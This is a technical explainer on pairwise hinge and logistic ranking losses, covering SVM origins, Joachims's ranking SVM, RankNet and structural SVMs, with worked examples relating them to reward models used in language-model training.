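# Max-margin ranking loss for preference and discriminator models: from support vector machines to language-model training

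## Learning a score from pairwise comparisons: the hinge and logistic losses

The max-margin ranking loss trains models to score the quality of an output. It compares the scores of two outputs, one of which is better. The loss is zero if the model scores the better output higher by at least a fixed amount, called the margin. Otherwise, the loss equals the shortfall. It is also called the pairwise hinge loss because its graph against the difference in scores is a line that falls until it reaches the margin, then stays flat. Support vector machines, a family of classifiers from the 1990s, are trained with a loss of the same shape. The main alternative is the logistic pairwise loss, a smooth curve that never becomes completely flat. It is now the usual choice for training models that score a chatbot's answers.

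Both losses train a scorer, a model that takes an output and its context (such as an answer and its question) and returns one number. Developers usually build a scorer from a language model by adding a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the answer's last token into a score, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A scorer is called a reward model when it supplies the signal for training another model, a reranker when it picks among candidates, and a discriminator when it separates good outputs from bad ones.

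### Why pairs

Training a scorer on pairwise comparisons avoids the need for a grading scale. Collecting grades and fitting them by regression would be more direct, but a strict rater may give a 3 to the same item that a generous rater gives a 4, and the regression has to fit both.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on human judgments of clips one to two seconds long. They asked for comparisons instead of scores mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently. They also ran a version in which a program that knew the true reward supplied the labels instead of people. On the robot tasks, a reward model that learned from these comparisons still did much better than one that learned to predict the true totals, so some of the advantage of comparisons is unrelated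 to inconsistent human judgments. It probably arose because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where clipping the rewards removed most of that variation, neither method won consistently.

Evidence is mixed on whether people judge pairs more consistently than they rate single items. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) compared the two methods on computer-generated gestures that accompany speech. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect agreement, pairwise judgments reached 0.77 and ratings 0.62, and the pairwise judgments were about six seconds faster per page. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) found almost no difference in agreement between raters of translations. Fourteen people compared pairs and sixteen graded single translations from 1 to 5. Agreement, on a measure where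 0 is chance, was 0.24 for pairs and 0.23 for grades, and the latter rose to 0.28 once the researchers standardized each person's grades. People agreed with their own earlier judgments more often on pairs (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. A model fitted to the standardized grades also tracked translation quality more closely than one fitted to the comparisons.

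Agreement between AI judges also depends on the question. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two language models judged six candidate replies in each of 300 situations. On the two traits at issue, their verdicts correlated at 0.71 when they compared replies directly and at 0.36 when they scored each reply separately. For general quality, their separate scores correlated at 0.59 to 0.78. It is therefore a reasonable default assumption that raters compare more reliably than they grade, but it is weakest where raters already share a scale or where someone can correct for their habits.

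Another reason to use pairs is that a grade depends on both the quality of the answer and the difficulty of the question, whereas two answers to the same question share its difficulty. Standard practice is therefore to compare outputs only if they answer the same prompt.

### The two losses

Write s for the score. For a pair of outputs to the same prompt, the score gap is

Δ = s(preferred output) − s(other output).

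A positive gap means that the scorer has the pair in the right order. The designer picks a margin m greater than zero, and the hinge loss is

max(0, m − Δ).

*A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (Goldberg, 2015) gives this formula with m = 1. Its typical use there involves no raters. The trainer corrupts a correct item and trains the network to score the original above the corrupted copy.

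Why not simply ask for the right order, with m = 0? Because a scorer that gave every output the same number would then have zero loss on every pair. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, make this complaint about the perceptron loss, an older objective that lacks a margin: nothing in it creates a gap, so training can end with flat scores. (Their own notation uses energies, which are low for good answers, so the signs are the other way round.)

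The logistic pairwise loss is

log(1 + exp(−Δ)),

with the natural logarithm. It comes from a model of how comparisons turn out, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Their model gives each item i a positive strength pᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). To get from strengths to scores, set pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) and divide top and bottom by exp(sᵢ). The probability becomes

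1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = σ(Δ),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Christiano and colleagues liken this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training then follows the usual statistical recipe of maximum likelihood: choose the scorer that makes the observed preferences most probable. For one pair that means minimizing −log σ(Δ), which is the logistic loss written another way.

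The S-curve is an assumption about how raters err. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe one version in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each output has a true score, the rater adds a personal bias to each score, and the rater picks the output with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is a different model, which Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Both models imply that the error rate approaches zero as the gap between true scores grows, but people can press the wrong button even when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95.

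The hinge loss is not derived from a probability model. Goldberg recommends hinge losses for tasks that require a hard decision but not a probability.

### A worked example

With a margin of m = 1, a scorer might order one pair correctly by more than the margin (Δ = 2), a second correctly but by less than the margin (Δ = 0.4), and a third incorrectly (Δ = −1). The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to Δ. For the hinge loss, it is −1 below the margin and 0 above it. Exactly at the margin, the loss has a corner, so software assigns a value. For the logistic loss, the gradient is −σ(−Δ), which is minus the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not happen.

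| Score gap Δ | Hinge loss | Hinge gradient | Logistic loss | Logistic gradient | Bradley–Terry probability of the observed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.127 | −0.119 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.513 | −0.401 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 | 1.313 | −0.731 | 0.27 |

A negative gradient means that widening the gap lowers the loss. Since Δ is the preferred score minus the other score, the gradients with respect to the two scores are equal in size and opposite in sign. Raising the preferred score or lowering the other therefore reduces the loss at the same rate. An actual update may not change the two scores by equal and opposite amounts, because all the outputs share one network.

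In the first row, the hinge gradient is exactly zero because the pair has cleared the margin. The pair has no further influence on training unless a later update brings the gap back below 1. The logistic loss still pushes this pair apart, with a gradient about 0.12 of its maximum size. That gradient shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. At a gap of 5 it would be 0.007, a sixtieth of the gradient for the Δ = 0.4 pair.

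Under the hinge loss, the near miss and the wrongly ordered pair have gradients of equal size, so each contributes half of the total across these three pairs. Under the logistic loss, the wrongly ordered pair contributes 58%, the near miss 32% and the settled pair 10%.

For a badly misordered pair the two losses nearly agree. At a gap of −10, each has a slope of about −1, and all that separates them is a constant. What the choice of loss really settles is how training treats pairs near the margin and beyond it. LeCun and colleagues describe the logistic loss as a "soft" hinge with an infinite margin. "Infinite" fits because no finite gap satisfies it. If a scorer already has every training pair in the right order, doubling all its scores lowers the logistic loss again, and so does doubling them once more. The hinge loss stops at zero as soon as the smallest gap reaches m. (Raters who contradict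 each other change this picture, and the two losses then recover different things from the data.)

### Neither loss fixes a zero

Adding 100 to every score the model gives changes neither loss, because both depend only on the gap between two scores. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing on its own. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the learned rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before training on them.

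The added constant can differ between prompts. If every training pair compares two answers to the same prompt, the scorer could add 5 to the score of every answer about cooking and subtract 5 from the score of every answer about tax without changing either loss. In practice the shared network probably limits such drift, but neither loss penalizes it. A higher score for an answer to one prompt than for an answer to another is therefore weak evidence that the first answer is better.

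Comparing answers to different prompts would fix these offsets relative to one another, and Sun and colleagues argue that the theory allows such comparisons. In their experiments, training on these pairs produced better scorers than training on same-prompt pairs, especially when the two answers to a prompt were similar in quality. However, their annotator was an existing reward model, which scores answers to every prompt on one scale. A human rater would have to decide whether a good limerick is better than a passable explanation of capital gains tax, and it is unclear whether people can make such judgments consistently.

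A score gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model, whereas the unit under the hinge loss depends on the margin m that the designer chooses. That choice can be arbitrary, as with the support vector machines in the next section.

### Scoring each output alone

The word "pairwise" can describe how a model judges outputs or how it is trained. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a study of reward models for image generation, uses "pairwise modeling" to mean a judge that reads two outputs together and picks the better one. The judge's choice may change when the outputs swap places. Ranking 16 outputs by comparing every pair also takes 120 comparisons, whereas a scorer needs only 16 calls. The scorers in this report read one output at a time and use pairs only in training, as does the scorer in the study's final method.

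The alternative to a pairwise loss is to train on single outputs, each labeled good or bad. The standard loss for this is binary cross-entropy, which is log(1 + exp(−s)) for a good output with score s and log(1 + exp(s)) for a bad one. It has the same form as the pairwise logistic loss but uses the score itself instead of the gap between two scores, so the zero point of the score scale matters again. If a good answer scores 5 and a bad one 3, the gap is 2, so the pairwise logistic loss is 0.127 and the hinge loss is 0. Binary cross-entropy totals 3.06, nearly all of it from the bad answer, because a score of 3 amounts to 95% confidence that the answer is good. Subtracting 4 from both scores leaves the pairwise losses unchanged but lowers binary cross-entropy to 0.63.

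The choice between labeling each output and comparing pairs depends partly on what the labels can express. Labels on individual outputs can record that both answers to a math problem are wrong, which a comparison cannot. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn whether a solution reaches the correct answer, as trained on individual labels, so they don't need two solutions to the same problem. If a developer instead pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one and trains on the gap between their scores, the result is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, whatever the source of the labels.

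Preference data can also be used with either loss. Sun and colleagues labeled the winner of each comparison good and the loser bad, then trained a classifier on the individual outputs. Its score estimates how likely an output is to beat a random opponent. Across more than 12,000 training runs, with six base language models and two sets of dialogues, the classifiers generally picked better responses than the Bradley–Terry scorers did. The Bradley–Terry scorers did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. This is a little surprising, since the simulated annotators' error rates followed a logistic curve, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But the scorers were small models that took fixed numerical summaries of the text as input, and the ranking might well change for a full language model trained end to end.

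## 1999 to 2005: ranking with support vector machines

The hinge loss came to ranking from the support vector machine (SVM), a method for assigning items to one of two classes. An SVM represents each item as a vector x of numbers, called features, that describe it. Training produces a weight vector w and an offset b. The SVM predicts one class if w·x + b is positive and the other if it is negative, where w·x is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The boundary between the classes, where w·x + b = 0, is a line for two features and a plane for three. This section calls it a plane for any number of features.

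If one plane separates the two classes in the training data, so do countless others. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, choose the plane with the widest gap between the classes. They give each item a label y, either +1 or −1, and require

y(w·x + b) ≥ 1

for every training item. The items nearest the boundary then lie on two parallel planes, w·x + b = 1 and w·x + b = −1. These planes are 2/‖w‖ apart, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the shortest w that satisfies the constraints gives the widest gap. The items that fix the position of the boundary are the support vectors, and removing any other item leaves the boundary where it was. The case for the widest gap rests partly on a bound: for separable data, the expected error rate on new items is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training items, however many features there are.

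Real classes often overlap, so that no plane satisfies every constraint. The obvious fallback is the plane with the fewest errors, but finding it is an NP-complete problem, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. Cortes and Vapnik penalize the size of the violations instead. Each item gets a slack variable ξ ≥ 0, and its constraint relaxes to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 − ξ. In the form that became standard, training minimizes

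½‖w‖² + C Σξ,

where the constant C sets the price of slack.

For any w and b, the smallest slack that satisfies an item's constraint is max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), which is a hinge loss. Substituting it for ξ removes the constraints and leaves a minimization of the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the weights. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie use this version in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* and note that it has the same set of solutions as the constrained one.

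### Ranking as classification of differences

Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (1999), in *Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression*, studied labels that have an order but no fixed spacing, such as "relevant", "partially relevant" and "irrelevant". In a companion paper, *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, they reduce the problem to two-class classification. A linear scorer, s(x) = w·x, puts x₁ above x₂ exactly when w·x₁ > w·x₂, or equivalently when w·(x₁ − x₂) > 0. To an SVM, x₁ − x₂ is one more vector to classify. If x₁ has the higher grade, the constraint is

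w·(x₁ − x₂) ≥ 1 − ξ.

The left side is the score gap Δ, so the smallest possible slack is max(0, 1 − Δ), which is the pairwise hinge loss with m = 1. The offset b cancels out. Herbrich and colleagues prove that the rate of wrongly ordered pairs equals the classification error on the differences, up to a constant factor. To turn scores back into grades, they put each boundary halfway between the closest items of neighboring grades.

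Herbrich and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with five grades, training on 5 to 45 items at a time. It ordered new pairs better than an SVM that treated the grades as unrelated classes. Support vector regression, which fits the grades as numbers, did about as well, but they attribute this to a regression setting that happened to match the spacing of the grades. They then tested the method on 107 documents that a medical database had returned for a question about hormone therapy. After training on 6 to 24 of them, it again beat the SVM with unrelated classes. One query is weak evidence about search engines, but the reduction doesn't depend on the experiment.

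### Learning from clicks

*Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) took its preference pairs from search logs, which cost almost nothing to collect. A click doesn't show that a page is relevant on an absolute scale. On an earlier search engine, three ranking methods of clearly different quality had nearly the same average rank for clicked links, between 6.04 and 6.26, probably because people scan the first few results and click on the best of what they see.

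A click carries information about the links above it. Joachims gives the example of a search for "support vector machine" in which the user clicked on results 1, 3 and 7. Someone who reads from the top must have passed over result 2 before clicking on 3, so 3 is probably better than 2. By the same reasoning, 7 is probably better than 2, 4, 5 and 6. We can't infer how 1 compares with 3, or anything about the results below 7.

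The ranking SVM describes the match between a query q and a document d by a feature vector Φ(q, d). For each preference, it requires

w·Φ(q, preferred) ≥ w·Φ(q, other) + 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0,

and training minimizes

½‖w‖² + C Σξ

over all the pairs from all the queries. Joachims's underlying goal was to minimize the number of wrongly ordered pairs, which is again computationally hard. The total slack is a workable substitute because a wrongly ordered pair has a slack of at least 1, so the total can never be smaller than the number of such pairs. The method compares documents only within a query, whereas Herbrich and colleagues put all items on one scale.

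The weights that Joachims published can be used to calculate the slack for an example pair. The largest weight was 0.60, for the similarity between the query and the page's title. The weight for being on CiteSeer, a library of scientific papers, was 0.22. Suppose the preferred result has a title similarity of 0.8 and is on CiteSeer, the other has a title similarity of 0.3 and is not, and they match in every other feature. The score gap is 0.60 × (0.8 − 0.3) + 0.22 = 0.52. The order is correct, but the gap is 0.48 short of the margin of 1, so the pair adds 0.48C to the objective.

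For the experiments, Joachims built Striver, a search engine that merged the results of Google, MSNSearch, Excite, Altavista and Hotbot. The features recorded a page's rank in each engine, how well it matched the query, and about 20,000 mostly yes-or-no facts about its address. The first training set came from 112 of Joachims's own queries in October 2001.

Every preference inferred from a click ranks a link above one that was displayed higher, so a scorer that simply reversed the displayed list would satisfy all of them. Joachims therefore added 50 constraints for each clicked page, each ranking that page above a random candidate. With enough training queries, the scorer violated only about 10% of the held-out preferences, far fewer than Google's or MSNSearch's own rankings did. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the two engines, because the displayed list combined their rankings and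 every click preference contradicts the order of that list.

The second experiment was a better test. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used Striver for their ordinary searches. After training on 260 of their queries, Striver merged the learned ranking with a rival one, so that however far down the results a user read, they had seen almost the same number of top links from each. Users couldn't tell which ranking a link came from.

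| Rival ranking | Queries with more clicks on learned ranking | Queries with more clicks on rival | Equal clicks | No clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 27 | 19 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

All three differences were statistically significant at the 95% level. Toprank interleaved the five engines' results by rank, without any learning. It is probably the most informative rival, because the learned ranking might have beaten Google alone just by having four more engines to draw on. The same people supplied the training clicks and the test clicks, so the result is about adapting to one group of users, which was Joachims's aim. (Researchers later used ranking SVMs to learn rewards from preferences as well.)

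### What the margin means

The margin of 1 in these constraints is a convention. Multiplying all the scores and the margin by the same positive number k turns the hinge loss into

max(0, km − kΔ) = k max(0, m − Δ).

Multiplying the margin and all the scores by k multiplies every loss by k, but it doesn't change the order of the outputs or which pairs fall short of the margin. So unless something else fixes the scale of the scores, the choice of margin only sets that scale. A scorer can meet a margin of 10 as easily as a margin of 1 by making its scores ten times as large.

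In an SVM, the penalty on the weights fixes it. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) describes the length of the weight vector as a scaling parameter for the loss: rescaling the weights leaves the number of errors alone but strongly affects both the hinge and the logistic loss. To see how the margin then interacts with C, write d for a difference vector and let training minimize

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, m − w·d).

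Now set w = mv, which measures the weights in units of the margin. The objective becomes

m² [ ½‖v‖² + (C/m) Σ max(0, 1 − v·d) ].

The factor m² in front doesn't affect which v is best, so training with margin m and parameter C gives the same ranking as training with margin 1 and parameter C/m. Doubling the margin has the same effect on the ranking as halving C, which makes the penalty on the weights relatively stronger. *The Lovász Hinge* (2015) similarly rescales a margin term in another setting and adjusts the regularization parameter to compensate.

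A small example with two features and two training pairs shows that the ratio can change the ranking itself. In one pair, the preferred output is ahead by 1 on the first feature; in the other, it is ahead by 0.2 on the second feature, and the outputs in each pair are otherwise equal. The best weights are min(C, m) for the first feature and min(0.2C, 5m) for the second. The last column of the table gives the score gap for a new pair in which output A is ahead by 1 on the first feature and behind by 1 on the second.

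| Margin m | Price C | C/m | Weights | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04, 0.008 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 1, 5 | −4 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 25 | 0.04, 0.2 | −0.16 |

A wins when C/m is 1 and loses when it is 25, whatever the margin m. At the lower ratio, the penalty on large weights keeps the second weight small, because a difference of only 0.2 would need a large weight to reach the margin. At the higher ratio, the penalty on slack is high enough to justify that weight. Tuning both m and C is therefore redundant for a linear ranking SVM. Joachims fixed the margin at 1 and chose C from values between 0.001 and 0.01 by testing on held-out training data.

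If some scorer can order every training pair correctly, the exact value of C/m stops mattering once it is large enough. Rosset and colleagues prove that, as the weight penalty vanishes, the hinge loss and the logistic loss both lead to the separator with the widest gap. The two losses can therefore differ a good deal in ordinary use and still agree on separable data when there is almost no penalty. Rosset and colleagues suspect, however, that a moderate penalty usually predicts better than this limit.

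Neural networks often have little or no weight penalty, but other parts of their training can fix the scale of the scores. The simplest case is a scorer with bounded output. If every score lies between −1 and 1, the largest possible gap is 2. A margin of 0.1 is then easy to meet, but no pair can meet a margin of 3, so with that margin every pair would keep a full-size gradient throughout training.

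The starting point and the learning rate (the size of each training step) also matter. If a linear scorer's weights start at zero and its only loss is the hinge, each step adds the difference vectors of the pairs that still fall short of the margin, multiplied by the learning rate. Doubling both the margin and the learning rate doubles the weights at every step and leaves every ordering unchanged. Doubling the margin alone therefore has the same effect on the orderings as halving the learning rate, so the choice of margin affects the result if training stops early. Collobert and Bengio (2004), in *Links Between Perceptrons, MLPs and SVMs*, likewise show that the learning rate or early stopping can control the margin after they remove the SVM's penalty term.

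A scorer that starts from a pretrained network already has a scale. If its typical score gaps are around 3, a margin of 0.1 gives zero loss on nearly all correctly ordered pairs, whereas a margin of 30 puts every pair below the margin, where the hinge loss is linear. In *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyze the case where every pair in a batch falls below the margin, for classifiers that learn by comparing positive examples with negative ones. The hinge update then depends only on the average gradients of the positive and negative scores. If that average direction does little to correct the worst errors, the hinge loss provides no other correction. They recommend the squared hinge, max(0, m − Δ)², because its gradient grows with the shortfall and still vanishes at the margin. Their experiments on 16 image and language tasks support the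 analysis.

Adding a second loss term with its own units, such as a logistic loss on the same scores, also fixes the scale. A score gap of 1 then again means a 73% chance of winning, and the hinge margin sets a required gap on that scale. Even when nothing fixes the scale, only the overall size of the margin is arbitrary. If margins differ between pairs, as in the methods from 2003 to 2006 that use larger margins for larger errors, their ratios still matter.

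### RankNet

In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues at Microsoft (2005) applied the logistic loss to the same score differences. They trained a neural network called RankNet on pairs of documents that a search engine had returned for the same query.

Burges and colleagues had several reasons for this design. They considered ordinal regression unnecessarily hard for search, since a search engine needs an order and has no use for boundaries between grades. They chose neural networks because these are flexible and often score new documents faster than SVMs with nonlinear scoring functions. These points would have applied equally to a network with a hinge loss. The case for the logistic loss itself was that it lets each pair carry a target probability P, the probability that the first document should rank higher. The loss for a pair is

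−PΔ + log(1 + exp(Δ)),

where Δ is the first document's score minus the second's. With P = 1 this is the logistic pairwise loss from before. If seven raters out of ten prefer the first document, P can be 0.7, and the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. For a tie, P is 0.5 and the best gap is zero. The probabilities also combine sensibly: if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6, the model implies that A beats C with probability 0.69. The plain hinge loss has no place for such targets.

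Burges and colleagues made little use of this freedom. They set every target to 0 or 1 except in one experiment with artificial data, where training on ties changed the accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

They also favored the logistic loss because it grows only linearly for badly misordered pairs, which they thought would make it more robust to wrong labels than a quadratic loss. The hinge loss also grows linearly, but the squared hinge grows quadratically, so this reasoning conflicts with the advice from Chen and colleagues. Which advice is better probably depends on whether the most badly misordered pairs are mostly the model's mistakes or the raters'.

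The main test used 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine, with up to 1,000 documents per query and 569 features per document. People had rated some of the documents from 1 to 5. Two thirds of the queries were used for training and provided about 3.5 million pairs. The test measured ranking quality by NDCG on the first 15 results. NDCG runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to results nearer the top of the list.

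| Method | NDCG on test queries | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| RankNet, two layers | 0.488 | 5 h 51 min |
| RankNet, one layer | 0.477 | 1 h 7 min |
| RankProp | 0.460 | 23 min |
| PRank, large-margin version | 0.454 | 10 h 23 min |
| PRank, linear | 0.412 | 11 min |
| PRank, quadratic | 0.327 | 39 h 52 min |

PRank learns a score together with the boundaries between grades, and RankProp trains a network by regression on targets that it keeps revising. The 95% confidence intervals were about ±0.01, so RankNet's lead over the other methods is reliable, but the benefit of the second layer is uncertain.

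The cleanest comparison in the table is between one-layer RankNet and linear PRank, which both compute a weighted sum of the features. RankNet did better, which supports training on pairs by gradient descent. But RankNet was not compared with a ranking SVM or a network trained with a pairwise hinge loss, so the results don't show whether the hinge loss would have done just as well on those pairs.

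Fast training also contributed a lot to RankNet's success. In Microsoft's retrospective *RankNet*, Burges recalls that the company's previous system took several days on a cluster of computers to train a ranker, while RankNet took a couple of hours on one machine. Burges came to think that fast training, which allows more experiments and more data, mattered more than the choice of algorithm, as long as the model was expressive enough.

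The retrospective also reports that RankNet reduced errors far down the list at the expense of the few links that users see. Its successor, LambdaRank, multiplies each pair's gradient by the change in NDCG that swapping the two documents would cause, which improved the rankings significantly. An unweighted hinge loss has the same weakness as RankNet, because it counts a pair near the bottom of the list as much as a pair at the top. Its gradients could be weighted in the same way.

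## 2003 to 2006: large-margin learning for parses, sequences and plans

A ranking SVM orders documents that a search engine has already retrieved, but many tasks have no such list of candidates. A tagger must choose a label for every word of a sentence, a parser must choose a tree that shows the sentence's grammar, and a robot's planner must choose a path across a map. Researchers call this structured prediction because each output has many parts that depend on one another.

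There are usually too many candidates to list. With 9 possible labels per word, a 20-word sentence has 9²⁰ possible label sequences, about 12 billion billion. One workaround is to have a simple model propose a short list, which a reranker then orders. Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira point out in *Conditional Random Fields* (2001) that if the simple model discards the correct output, the reranker can't recover it.

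Wrong outputs also differ in how wrong they are. A sequence with one bad label out of twenty is much closer to correct than a sequence with ten, yet a ranking SVM would require the same margin of 1 against both. Between 2003 and 2006, several groups extended the hinge loss to address both problems by comparing the correct output with every other possible output and penalizing worse mistakes more heavily.

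### Scores that add up over parts

The extension relies on a score that is a sum over small parts of the output. As in the ranking SVM, the score is w·Φ, but the features Φ now describe an input together with a whole candidate output. For a parse tree, the features can count how often each grammar rule occurs, so the tree's score is the total weight of its rules. For a label sequence, some features link each label to its word and others link it to the next label.

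If only neighboring labels interact, the Viterbi algorithm can find the highest-scoring sequence without listing every one. It works through the sentence from left to right and, for each possible label of the current word, keeps only the best sequence so far that ends in that label, since a lower-scoring one can't be part of the best full sequence. Moving to the next word then takes 9 × 9 = 81 comparisons, or about 1,500 for the 20-word sentence. The CKY algorithm similarly builds the best parse tree for each stretch of words from the best trees for shorter stretches.

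### The structured hinge loss

Write error(y) for the badness of output y, such as its number of wrong labels, with error(correct) = 0. The score gap for y is

Δ(y) = s(correct) − s(y).

The simplest large-margin rule requires Δ(y) ≥ 1 for every wrong y, with some slack for violations. Here the first departure from the ranking SVM appears. Joachims gave every pair its own slack variable. Tsochantaridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2004), in *Support Vector Machine Learning for Interdependent and Structured Output Spaces*, give each training example a single slack variable ξ, which all its wrong outputs share. It has to cover the largest shortfall, so the loss depends only on the worst violator. The same four researchers explain in a longer paper that this gives a tighter bound on the training error than separate slacks do. (That paper is Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large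 Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*. They call their method the structural SVM.)

There are two ways to bring in the error. Margin rescaling demands a larger gap for a worse output:

Δ(y) ≥ error(y) − ξ.

Taskar, Guestrin and Koller, in *Max-Margin Markov Networks* (2003), introduced this rule for the case where the error is the number of wrong labels. The smallest slack that satisfies the constraint for every y is the largest value of error(y) − Δ(y). Substituting the definition of Δ(y) gives the structured hinge loss:

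max over y of [error(y) + s(y)] − s(correct).

The maximum includes the correct output, which contributes exactly zero, so the loss can never be negative.

Slack rescaling, which Tsochantaridis and colleagues proposed, keeps the margin at 1 and multiplies each shortfall by the error. The constraint is Δ(y) ≥ 1 − ξ/error(y), and the loss becomes

max over wrong y of error(y) × max(0, 1 − Δ(y)).

Suppose that the correct output scores 2.0. Candidate A has one error and scores 1.5, while candidate B has three errors and scores 0.5.

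| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Loss | Worst violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 0.5 | 1.5 | | |
| Margin rescaling | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 | B |
| Slack rescaling | 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 | A |

Under margin rescaling, training raises the correct output's score and lowers output B's. Under slack rescaling, the correct output already outscores B by the required margin of 1, so training raises the correct output's score and lowers output A's instead.

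Both losses are at least as large as the error of the output the scorer chooses. If the scorer picks a wrong output y, that output's gap Δ(y) is zero or negative, so error(y) − Δ(y) and error(y) × (1 − Δ(y)) are both at least error(y). Reducing either loss therefore limits the training error, such as the number of wrong labels.

One reason Tsochantaridis and colleagues favor slack rescaling is that if the units of the error change, say from a count of wrong labels to a percentage, dividing C by the same factor leaves the trained weights unchanged. This isn't true of margin rescaling, but the difference seems minor. With margin rescaling, multiplying C by the factor rescales all the weights and leaves every prediction unchanged, by the same algebra as for m and C in the ranking SVM.

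The example illustrates their second reason, which is more serious. B scores too far below the correct output to be predicted in its place, but margin rescaling still pushes its score down because it has many errors. An output with 20 errors would need to score 20 below the correct one, and training could keep lowering its score while an output with one error still scored close to the correct one.

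Margin rescaling often makes the worst violator easier to find, though. If the error is the number of wrong labels, it adds up over the parts of the output as the score does, so one can add 1 to the score of every wrong label at every position and run the Viterbi algorithm as usual. This doesn't work for slack rescaling, which multiplies the error by the shortfall. For that case, Tsochantaridis and colleagues suggest finding the best-scoring output for each possible value of the error and then comparing these outputs, which takes a more complicated search.

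### Max-margin Markov networks

A Markov network is a model in which each label interacts directly with only a few others. Taskar and colleagues used this structure to shrink the training problem. An equivalent form of the problem, called the dual, has one non-negative variable for every possible output. For each training example these variables add up to C, so dividing them by C gives values that can be treated as a probability distribution over outputs. The objective depends only on the average error and average features under this distribution, and both can be computed from just the probabilities of single labels and of neighboring pairs.

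For an eight-letter handwritten word, 208 variables for single letters and 4,732 for pairs of adjacent letters can replace about 209 billion variables for whole words, with extra constraints to keep the two smaller sets consistent. The replacement is exact when the links between labels contain no loops. It also requires an error measure that is a sum over the parts, which rules out some useful measures.

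Taskar and colleagues tested the method on about 6,100 words handwritten by 150 people. Each letter was a 16-by-8 image of black or white pixels. They trained on about 600 words at a time, tested on the rest and averaged the results over ten splits. With the pixels as plain features, the method got 16% fewer letters wrong than a conditional random field, the logistic counterpart described below. With a cubic kernel, which lets an SVM use combinations of up to three features without listing them, it got 45% fewer wrong than the conditional random field.

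The 16% figure is a better measure of the loss's effect because the two models used the same features. The 45% figure also includes the benefit of the kernel, which the conditional random field couldn't use because it would have needed an enormous number of parameters. Being able to use kernels was still a practical advantage of the hinge loss.

In a second test, models learned from the web pages of three computer science departments and labeled those of a fourth as course, faculty, student, project or other. Max-margin training reduced the error rate by 40% compared with likelihood training of a model with the same features. Links between pages form loops, so training relied on approximations, and some of the gain may come from how well each loss works with them.

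### The cutting-plane algorithm

Tsochantaridis and colleagues took another route, which also handles errors that don't add up over parts. Their structural SVM minimizes

½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σξ

over n training examples, subject to one constraint for every wrong output of every example. Most of those constraints never matter, because some other constraint is stricter. The cutting-plane algorithm looks for the few that do:

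1. Start with no constraints and with all weights at zero.
2. Take a training example and find its worst violator under the current weights.
3. Compute the slack that the example needs for the constraints already collected.
4. If the worst violator needs more slack than that, by more than a small tolerance ε, add its constraint to the collection.
5. Solve the problem again with the constraints collected so far.
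6. Go on to the next example, and stop once a full pass adds nothing.

When all weights are zero, every output has the same score, so the first constraint for an example involves an output with the largest possible error. Later constraints involve outputs that currently score close to or above the correct one, or whose error is large enough to require a large margin.

When the algorithm stops, none of the constraints falls short by more than ε, including the billions that it never wrote down. If one did, step 2 would have found it. The algorithm also has to stop reasonably soon. Each new constraint raises the minimum of the objective by at least a fixed amount, and that minimum can never exceed CE, where E is the largest possible error, because setting all weights to zero already achieves CE or less. For margin rescaling, the number of constraints is at most the larger of

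2nE/ε and 8CER²/ε²,

where R is the greatest length of the difference between the features of a correct output and those of a wrong one. The number of possible outputs doesn't appear in the bound.

Step 2 is the hard part because it requires a search over all possible outputs, and each kind of output and each kind of error needs its own search algorithm. Steps 3 to 5 are ordinary SVM training on a modest number of constraints, which general software can handle.

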